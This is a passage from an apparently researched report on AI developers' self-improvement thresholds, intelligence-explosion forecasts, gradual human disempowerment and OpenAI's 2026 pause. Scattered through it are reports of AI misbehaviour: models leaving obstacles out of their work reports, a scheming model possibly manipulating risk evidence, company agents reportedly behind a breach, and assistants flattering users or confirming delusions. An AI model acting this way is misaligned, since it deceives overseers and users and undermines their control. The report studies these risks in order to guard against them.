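| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI research, as shown by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard |
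| Anthropic | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams; the working test is compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, and a risk report with outside review |

OpenAI says it will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, and must have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. Work on the Critical safeguards therefore has to start before High. But OpenAI requires only better security at High, so it could meet that requirement without having made the other investments.

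In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its test concerns the pace of overall AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. Researchers might work twice as fast but still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish, so overall progress would speed up much less. Models could have crossed the threshold sooner if the test had measured researchers' productivity.

Anthropic also used to have an earlier threshold. From March 2025, its policy set one level for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic later said that the lower level was increasingly hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks after that, its rewritten policy kept only a threshold for models that could do the work of whole research teams. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic had to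 argue that it had identified and reduced the most immediate risks from misaligned models. The new policy requires a similar argument for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, but automating a junior researcher's job no longer triggers any requirement by itself. Anthropic says that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that a developer past its research threshold make a strong argument on three points:

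- No outside user or thief, even with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with the model.
- The same is true of malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to and including the chief executive.
- The models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

Anthropic thinks the first point probably requires SL4 security, as its expert weapons threshold does. It doesn't promise to make the full argument regardless of what its competitors do. Its own plan is more modest, though it had launched the security projects by April.

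### Where current models stand

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the whole GPT-5.6 family below High for self-improvement. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra was still below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High on the most realistic of the company's tests, which requires a model to find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI reported a score of 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs.

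OpenAI chose debugging because a bug can waste expensive computing time and delay a result, and because finding one mostly means searching through a lot of information. It therefore expects improvement in debugging to be an early sign of faster research. In its other tests, a model must write fast code for OpenAI's own chips, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within five hours, and solve 72 machine-learning competition problems. The score on the training-speed test is the share of the baseline time that a model saves, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but OpenAI cautions that tuning a small model doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and run a frontier training project.

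All five tests give the model a goal and a way to measure success. They provide little evidence about whether it can choose a promising question, which may be the harder part of research.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol remains below High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra is the first model with this rating that it has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier. He credits OpenAI for admitting the result and accepts that its additional monitoring and alignment checks have some value, but doubts they would be enough if it mattered most.

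Anthropic still considers its models well below its threshold. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that AI was not yet causing a dramatic acceleration. In September, two months before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, the company reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and called the risk from automated research low.

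These judgements are compatible with OpenAI's because the thresholds differ. A model can meet OpenAI's High level by being an excellent assistant to every researcher in a company, even if it cannot replace any of them. Anthropic's threshold requires something closer to replacing researchers, or an effect on the whole field's progress.

Anthropic counts only the acceleration that AI itself causes, which is hard to measure. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models recently improved about twice as fast as before, which seems to match the speedup in Anthropic's definition, but companies have also bought more chips and hired more people. To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's contribution.

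### Whether OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late

A May 2026 critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical threshold would stop development only after years' worth of progress. It focuses on the requirement that a model produce new generations in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months. If "several" means six, models would make the equivalent of 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the threshold applied, which the critique rounds up to three years.

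The estimate depends on the length of "several months", which OpenAI doesn't specify. Three months would give 15 months of progress instead of 30. The estimate also leaves out progress made while the pace is rising, because the critique assumes that it jumps immediately to five times the old one. If the pace rose evenly over six months, models would make another 18 months of progress during that time. Even without this addition, 30 months of progress would take models past two or three thresholds spaced 12 months apart before OpenAI had to stop.

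OpenAI's text contains a partial answer, since it calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent. Either is enough to make a model Critical, so if such an agent appeared before progress accelerated, OpenAI would have to halt without waiting several months. The critique dismisses this condition on the grounds that AI that already does research better than the best people is no early warning, but a halt on the day such an agent appeared would still prevent most of the acceleration.

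The more serious problem is that OpenAI doesn't define a superhuman research agent or name a test for one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers tests for Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity, but its section on self-improvement covers tests for High capability. Without an agreed test, OpenAI staff could argue about whether an agent is superhuman until the lagging indicator settled the question.

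The critique also objects that nobody can measure a fivefold speed-up. It cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and adds that progress in later stages of training is even harder to measure. But the ends of that range differ by a factor of about three, so a fivefold change should still stand out. A twofold change, which is Anthropic's test, could easily fall within the uncertainty. The critique favors Anthropic's lower figure because it would apply sooner, but a threshold closer to normal progress is also easier to dispute.

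Anthropic's test may also lag behind the change it is meant to detect. Anthropic has decided that a model can't cross the threshold while overall progress is steady or slowing, so the company needs evidence that progress has sped up. Before that decision, a forecast might have been enough, because the threshold applies to a model that "could" compress two years of progress into one.

As a replacement, the critique proposes halting development when METR's time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher takes to produce a paper for a leading conference. An independent body would make the decision. This would add outside oversight where the critique found none, since self-improvement was the only tracked category in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 without an outside evaluator.

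The two-month figure is less ready to use because it equals about 320 working hours, and METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Someone would first have to build a new set of very long tasks. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, rising from 16 to 320 hours takes 4.3 doublings, or about 15 months. That is less than the roughly two years of preparation hoped for in the critique.

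The criticism of the lagging indicator is correct, because a company that waited for it would have no time left for any safeguard with a long fixed lead time. OpenAI can avoid this by treating High as the signal to start work on the Critical safeguards, as intended. GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached High, but the 2025 framework still does not specify those safeguards, so the first task is to decide what they are.

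### How fast the speed-up might be

On 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In an intelligence explosion, AI progress speeds up rapidly because AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

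| Forecaster | Chance of such an explosion before 2029 | Other forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Above 50% | Superintelligence in 2027 |
| Erdil | About 20% | Median date of 2040 for full automation |

Erdil gave a one in five chance of enormous change within about two years and an even chance that full automation takes more than 13 years. These figures concern different events, but together they span a wide range of outcomes. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that society needs a workable plan either way.

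The disagreement between the two forecasts makes little difference to much safety work. A planner who accepts a 10% chance of being late has to be ready before 2029 on either forecast, so work that takes two years has to start now. The disagreement matters more for disruptive measures such as a long pause in development, which are easier to justify at a probability of 50% than at 20%.

Some people expect the speed-up even sooner. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. Patel has long argued that models' weakness at learning limits their usefulness, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he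 expects superintelligence by 2030.

The case for a slower speed-up rests largely on judgement. In September, Patel spoke to three AI researchers: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. According to 张's Chinese report on the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, all three found a tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity within two years credible. They also described obstacles that might keep such a rise from becoming an explosion.

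Schulman pointed out that new models amaze people at first and then seem dull, and he thought this cycle could repeat more often than people expect because models lack research judgement. Millidge worried that an AI system would have to repeatedly set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and choose the next goal without going off course. O'Neill distinguished research with a measurable target, which AI can automate, from open-ended research that changes the field. His example was the decision to train a model to predict the next word of ordinary text, at a time when DeepMind hoped to reach intelligence through games. No existing measure of success would have led an optimiser to that idea. If further progress needs another idea of this kind, and current systems can't produce it, the speed-up could stall.

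The arithmetic of fixed lead times applies to AI research as well. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If AI makes half of the research work ten times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times faster. AI would need to speed up about 56% of the work tenfold to reach Anthropic's twofold threshold, and about 89% to reach OpenAI's fivefold threshold. The remaining work might be waiting for large training runs or deciding what to try next. The fivefold threshold is therefore hard to reach, but that gives planners little reassurance, because the safeguard in the earlier example would be late at any speedup above 1.5 times.

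### Faster safety research

Automation could speed up safety research too. OpenAI's debugging test includes six tasks in which a model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments, with no hint of what to look for. A model that gets better at these tasks is directly useful for checking other models. Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence, and he describes a hope that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

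If all the work on a nine-month safety project went five times faster, the project would take 1.8 months and fit within the 2.4 months between thresholds. If safety research sped up only threefold, which could easily happen, the project would take three months and finish late. Capability research often has a score to improve, whereas Schulman expects defining what people actually want from AI to remain human work for longest. METR's failure to get useful test designs from models also suggests that safety research will be harder to speed up. Companies would also have to give safety research a large share of their AI labour while competitors used theirs to build stronger models.

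Theft of an AI system could remove even this chance. Christiano argues that companies should stop making algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. If China stole a system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Companies therefore have to build this security before the explosion, largely at human speed, to preserve the time in which AI might solve the alignment problem.

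People would also need to trust the results. Anthropic warns that by the time a model crosses its research threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the company's own risk assessments, and a scheming model could manipulate the evidence. Reports can mislead even without scheming. According to Mowshowitz, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Careful checking by people is slow. At five times the pace, finishing the nine-month project within 2.4 months would leave people no more than about three weeks for checks.

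## Gradual disempowerment

People may hand research and many other kinds of work to AI systems because the systems are faster or cheaper. If this happens across the economy and government, people could lose control over their future even though every AI system does what its owner asks and nobody uses one as a weapon. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) is the best-known argument that this danger exists.

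### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues think markets and governments serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's labour and thinking. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore all these people's wishes for long. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

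AI reduces companies' dependence on people. Once an AI system can do a job more cheaply than a person, a company that keeps the person may lose business to competitors that don't. As AI replaces more workers, those workers have less money to spend and less leverage when they threaten to strike. People can lose influence this way even if managers don't intend it.

Culture may also drift as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. In the past, a society whose ideas left its members unable to work would decline, which limited how harmful those ideas could become. That limit weakens when machines do the work.

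A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages, and uses AI for administration and policing, needs much less from its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares such a government with states that are funded by oil and have little reason to look after their people. The paper wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries are better evidence that a government can provide for its citizens while giving them little say.

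Changes in one area also speed up changes in the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on politics, win looser rules and automate faster. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* notes that people with an economic interest in AI are already turning that interest into political influence, so this doesn't require AIs to do the lobbying. If the public comes to see decisions by AI as normal or even fairer, resistance to both the economic and the political changes weakens.

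At the end of this process, people might be unable to command resources or influence what happens to them. In the worst case, they couldn't secure food or safety. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe because it could be permanent.

### Why no test of a model can mark the deadline

Suppose an insurer pays a person $30 to handle a claim. An AI system could do it for $2, plus $20 for a person to check the result and an average of $10 for the remaining mistakes. That totals $32, so the insurer keeps its staff. Without the check, the average cost of mistakes rises to $15 but the total falls to $17, so the insurer replaces its staff. The same model therefore displaces people only if neither the law nor the insurer's own policy requires a human check.

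Testing a model can't show whether it will lead to gradual disempowerment, because the same model could leave people in charge in one country and displace them in another, depending on wages, laws and public attitudes. Even if every company stopped training new models, businesses and governments could keep adopting existing ones for years.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) argue that existing evaluations cover a model's capabilities, safety and alignment, but not its structural effects on who makes decisions.

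### When the change becomes too costly to reverse

Handing a task to AI does not disempower people if they can easily take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence together with the permanent loss of any realistic means of restoring it. For this threat, the date when reversal becomes too difficult replaces the crossing date in the formula for the latest start. That date may come well before reversal becomes impossible.

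Lost skills are one reason gradual disempowerment becomes harder to reverse. Suppose a tax office replaces its caseworkers with AI and later wants human caseworkers again. If training takes three years and each experienced caseworker can train two people at a time, the office can triple its experienced staff every three years.

| Experienced caseworkers left | Time to restore the original number |
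|---|---|
| One in 3 | 3 years |
| One in 9 | 6 years |
| One in 27 | 9 years |
| None | Impossible without outside help |

Going from one in three to one in 27 saves the office less money than the first round of cuts did, but adds six years to the recovery. Taxpayers might not notice, since the AI may be doing the work well. The office would only find out how dependent it was on the AI when it tried to change course.

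People can lose political influence in a similar way. Workers can demand a reversal most effectively while employers still need them, but by the time most people feel the loss, they may have little bargaining power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle losses of control might go undetected until people have ceded their authority. Competition also makes reversal harder, because a country that went back to human officers or managers could fall behind rivals that did not.

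Nobody knows at what points the loss of human influence would become too hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues list finding these points as a research priority, along with separating helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, and measuring which remedies work. Planners can still use a guess to set a deadline. If reversal might become too hard in ten years and tax reform takes eight, the reform has to start within two years, when people may still have nearly all their present influence.

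### What to measure

Several indicators could at least show the direction of change. The website *Tracking AI Influence* already gathers some, but Moon and Boudreaux find no widely accepted measure of how far AI has eroded human decision-making.

| Indicator | Available data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Official US figures every quarter since 1947 | Fell for decades before current AI |
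| Employment by age and exposure to AI | US payroll data | Counts jobs, not influence |
| Governments' dependence on taxes on wages | Can be estimated from public accounts | Income tax also covers investment income |
| Decisions made without human review | No general series | A review may be a formality |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | No general series, though any organisation could test it | Misses problems that managers notice and ignore |
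| Time needed to restore human control | No general series | Hard to test without trying it |

The best-documented indicator, the US labor share, has moved in the worrying direction. The latest quarterly figure is a record low, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share ranged from roughly 60% to 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). On another measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

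AI can explain only a small part of the fall in US workers' share of national income. According to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), the labour share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. At least 9 points of the 13-point fall therefore came before today's AI. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the decline reflects weaker bargaining power, older kinds of automation or changes in how businesses record income. A further fall would be stronger evidence that AI was contributing if it were fastest in the industries and jobs where AI use had grown most.

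Payroll data could reveal such a pattern earlier. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) introduced a dashboard, built with ADP Research, that tracks employment by workers' age and their occupations' exposure to AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said at Yale in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far. He also saw signs that AI was substituting for labour in some sectors, especially for younger and less experienced workers.

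Tax dependence bears more directly on the state, since it measures how much revenue a government would lose if its citizens stopped earning. Analysts would have to read it alongside the labour share, because a government could keep taxing wages heavily out of habit even as wages became a small part of the economy, or cut those taxes for reasons unrelated to AI.

For decisions, Moon and Boudreaux propose measures based on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a choice if they agree. Suppose any two of three officials can approve a benefits claim, so the smallest decisive coalitions are the three possible pairs. If AI replaces one official, every pair still includes a person, but if it replaces two, the two AI systems can approve a claim by themselves. The smallest coalitions have two members in each case, so their size alone would not reveal the change. Moon and Boudreaux therefore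 also track who belongs to the coalitions and how decision-making power is distributed among them.

Their model ends with a single smallest coalition deciding everything, and they suggest monitoring how far a society is from that state. Even a coalition made up only of people would leave everyone outside it without influence. AI can also gain control without a vote by shaping which options reach the people who decide. If an AI system narrows 200 possible budgets down to three, the officials who choose among them have much less influence than their formal powers suggest.

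Human review can also be a formality. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing reviewers with examples they ought to flag. An agency might report that a person checks every decision, but if its staff caught only 10 of 100 planted errors, those checks would provide little control. A reply to the post adds that institutions can fail even after a reviewer finds a problem, for example because they fear legal liability or respond too slowly.

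### Surveys of AI adoption

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI and has found the highest rates in the information sector, which includes publishing and software. Gallup asks US employees how often they use AI at work and finds that many more use it occasionally than every day. The consulting firm McKinsey surveys companies and finds that many more use AI than see any effect on operating profit.

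These surveys measure different things, so they can't be combined into one adoption rate. Business surveys count a small shop the same as a large employer unless they adjust for size, while Gallup counts people. Together they suggest that AI has spread widely but that most employees don't yet rely on it every day, which leaves plenty of room for further change and some time to prepare.

Adoption rates are a very poor measure of influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people may use AI to write all their code without losing control in any important sense. Someone who never uses AI can lose influence if a bank or welfare office uses it to decide their case. A low adoption rate is therefore only mildly reassuring, since a few uses in powerful institutions could matter more than millions of emails drafted by AI.

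Studies of how work changes are more useful. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies, which found employees moving into supervisory roles. With the same job title, employees could gain influence if they can question and overrule the AI, or lose it if they mainly approve its output.

### Evidence from conversations with AI

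In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They rated the assistant's potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. They mostly measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or what they did next.

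Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software. In some conversations, users asked the assistant for the exact wording of romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged.

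An AI model assigned the ratings. They were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but one level separates "moderate" from "severe", so the count of severe cases could be very inaccurate. In separate data from users who rated their conversations, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't explain the rise, which may reflect a change in who sends feedback.

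Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average. Companies that train assistants on users' immediate reactions could therefore encourage dependence without meaning to. The higher ratings are the study's most relevant result for gradual disempowerment because they show how people might choose something that reduces their control.

The study doesn't show that society as a whole is losing influence. Sharma and colleagues describe that larger scenario as more permanent and structural, with people shut out of important systems altogether. They suggest that teams of people and AI assistants could connect what they studied to this scenario. If such teams outcompete people working without AI but produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, important work could drift away from human values before any AI works alone.

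### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, raises several objections. He thinks that if AI systems are aligned, the leaders of governments and AI companies will have truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them. These leaders would number only a few dozen and would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also argues that people could benefit from handing decisions to aligned AI, since humans are often selfish or incompetent.

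However, a warning doesn't remove the competition that caused the problem. Two governments might both understand that replacing their officers with AI is dangerous and still do it because each fears the other. Also, an AI system can be aligned with an institution without being aligned with the people it serves. A tax authority's AI might be excellent at collecting tax but have no reason to help citizens who want to abolish the authority.

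Davidson finds another version of the threat more convincing. In it, many companies compete to sell AI, and customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger. Truthful systems remain on sale, but most people distrust them or ignore their warnings. The approval ratings in the Claude study make this scenario a little more plausible.

His doubts are more about who ends up with power than about whether most people lose it. He agrees that owners and officials could gain greatly as ordinary people's labour loses its value. A safeguard that protects most people's influence would be useful whether a few people or nobody ended up in control, so his objection gives little reason to postpone its deadline.

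### Ownership and voting

People could keep their economic power by owning the AI systems. Davidson notes that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it heavily and distribute the proceeds. People with money would also still choose which cultural products to pay for.

Most people own too little capital to live on, so in an economy without jobs they would depend on the state to redistribute it. Capital owners would need the state to enforce their property rights. Someone who loses their savings today can usually work, but without jobs, a single confiscation could leave them with nothing. Buyers' choices are also a weaker safeguard if AI-made culture shapes what they want.

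David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives two historical examples from England in his interview with Wiblin. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see industrialisation coming, but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings once had absolute power but became figureheads. The examples show that formal ownership and office can outlast real influence. They are less persuasive as evidence that this happens quietly, because Parliament's supporters executed one king and overthrew another as the monarchy lost power.

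According to Reuters, the US midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI buildout. This is good evidence that voters can still correct the course of AI development, but it doesn't show that they will be able to when governments need less from them. That uncertainty is a reason to pass protective laws while elections still have this effect.

### Is there time to correct it?

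Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. Gradual change gives people time to see what is going wrong, and they will understand it better than anyone can today. More capable AI could help them respond. A hidden AI takeover might offer no such opportunity, so he considers work on takeover more urgent.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption in gradual scenarios that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Workers who lost their jobs might force a government to slow AI down long before they lost their influence. The midterm backlash makes this possibility hard to dismiss.

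But slow change is easier to correct only if people notice it and can still act. The labour share has fallen for decades without an agreed explanation. If automated research speeds up AI progress, the economic change may not be slow, and legislatures would still need years to respond. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, CBS News quotes researchers who say the time to prepare is now, which is the opposite of Davidson's advice.

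Some of the work can reasonably wait. Nobody can design a good tax system today for an economy that may not exist for 15 years. Measurement has to start early, because an agency can't tell in 2032 whether its reviewers have become less careful unless it tested them in 2026. Efforts to keep enough trained staff to take back important work also have to start before those staff leave. Both take little effort compared with the possible loss, so they are worth starting even if Davidson is right about the odds.

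### Who could hold the deadline

The three company frameworks described earlier have no threshold for gradual disempowerment, and adding one would help only a little. A company can withhold a model until its safeguards work, but it can't decide how many officials a government employs or how a country taxes wages. If it withheld a model, its customers could buy a competitor's. The company would also profit from the adoption that the threshold was meant to limit.

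Legislatures are better placed to keep to this deadline. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They want organisations to track over time who makes decisions and assess whether they could restore human decision-making. They also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology include the makeup of decisive coalitions when it measures AI risks.

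A law could turn these measurements into if-then commitments. If reviewers at a benefits agency caught fewer than 80% of planted errors, for instance, the agency would have to pause further automation until they improved. If taxes on wages fell below a set share of revenue, a tax on AI could take effect automatically. The thresholds would be political choices, and the agency's auditors would need to be independent of it.

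*Position* argues for passing its proposed tax early, before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Norway's experience with oil supports the general point, since the country was an established democracy before it became a major producer and has remained one. If the tax took effect automatically, supporters would also not need to win a new vote after people had lost influence, though a later government could still repeal it. Competition between countries would push governments to repeal it, and an agreement among the leading AI states would reduce that pressure.

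AI companies would still have to supply evidence that governments can't collect themselves. Sharma and colleagues could study 1.5 million conversations because Anthropic had access to them. Regular reports of this kind from several companies, using the same definitions each time, would show whether people were relying more on AI.

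## What companies did when thresholds were reached

An if-then commitment is tested when a model reaches the threshold and waiting would hurt the company. OpenAI faced this test in August 2026 and stopped some of its work for several weeks. Anthropic had rewritten its policy that February, before its models reached the levels at which the old version might have required a pause.

### OpenAI's pause, date by date

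OpenAI's 2025 framework committed the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 6 August, after several days of testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face incident | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then restored this work case by case |
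| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Training and tests could continue if they met the new security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of projects to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment work first.

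OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra gradually. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get it within days. The release came 27 days after the warning.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model to produce output) being monitored. This figure applies only to monitored work, though Constantin called it a fifth of the machine. If that work took up 30% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would take up another 6%. Unlike the pause, monitoring will continue for as long as OpenAI runs such models.

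Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimate the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. She also notes that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The lost research time probably cost more, but OpenAI gave no figure for it.

### What the threshold caused

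The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which drew the most attention, was probably a response to the Hugging Face incident rather than to the threshold. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused this training after the incident to make its training systems more secure. The dates also support this explanation. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so if it had ended by then, it had begun by 4 August, two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra.

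| Measure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Stopping research models from running code or using internet tools | The incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The incident |
| Monitoring all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the incident |
| Monitoring all other use of Astra with tools | The threshold |
| Strictest security for Astra, and a pause for work that fell short | The threshold |
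| Holding the largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August | Both, along with doubts about alignment |

The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not directly delay the September release. OpenAI wanted a more secure training environment and better evidence of alignment before going ahead with the run. Altman had said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

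OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This statement fits the rules for Astra but is hard to reconcile with the company's explanation of the two-week pause. The breach appears to have stopped more work than the threshold did, though the threshold determined which model got the strictest treatment. The Critical warning came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered that its agents were behind the breach, so nobody can tell how the company would have responded to the threshold alone.

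### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Read literally, the framework required a full halt, but OpenAI continued some of the work under rules it was still putting in place. It could argue that Astra was only possibly Critical in August and that the new rules were the missing specification. By the time it officially rated Astra Critical, it considered the safeguards adequate and had already restarted the large run. OpenAI therefore never officially rated a model Critical while considering its safeguards inadequate.

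OpenAI acted before it was certain, which was better than waiting, and the new protections were substantial. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged that its own work met it, and chose when to announce the rating. Outsiders helped test the model, but none could extend the pause.

A wait of 27 days was enough partly because OpenAI had strengthened its protections against cyber misuse with every launch since its first High model in February. A company that began building classifiers and training refusals on the day of the warning would have needed much longer.

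According to Axios, Toner saw the pause as a positive sign and argued on X that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate but expected its length to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. He also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Fear of losing staff can make a company keep a voluntary promise, but only while they are hard to replace.

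### What replaced Anthropic's pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. GovAI points out that this promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to regulate.

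Version 3.0 of the policy, effective 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations describe the safety argument every frontier developer should be able to make at each threshold. Anthropic's own plans are less demanding, particularly on protection against theft by states.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One is to develop a largely automated search that finds more jailbreaks than the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Another is to propose a "regulatory ladder" of laws that become stricter as the risk grows. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't reach it. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed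 to delay a model if its safeguards weren't ready. Missing a roadmap goal doesn't delay anything, though it does some harm to the company's reputation.

Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. They also cover internal models that pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it must publish a discussion of the risk within 30 days of recognising it. The company also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of competitors' models.

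The remaining promises to delay depend on competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
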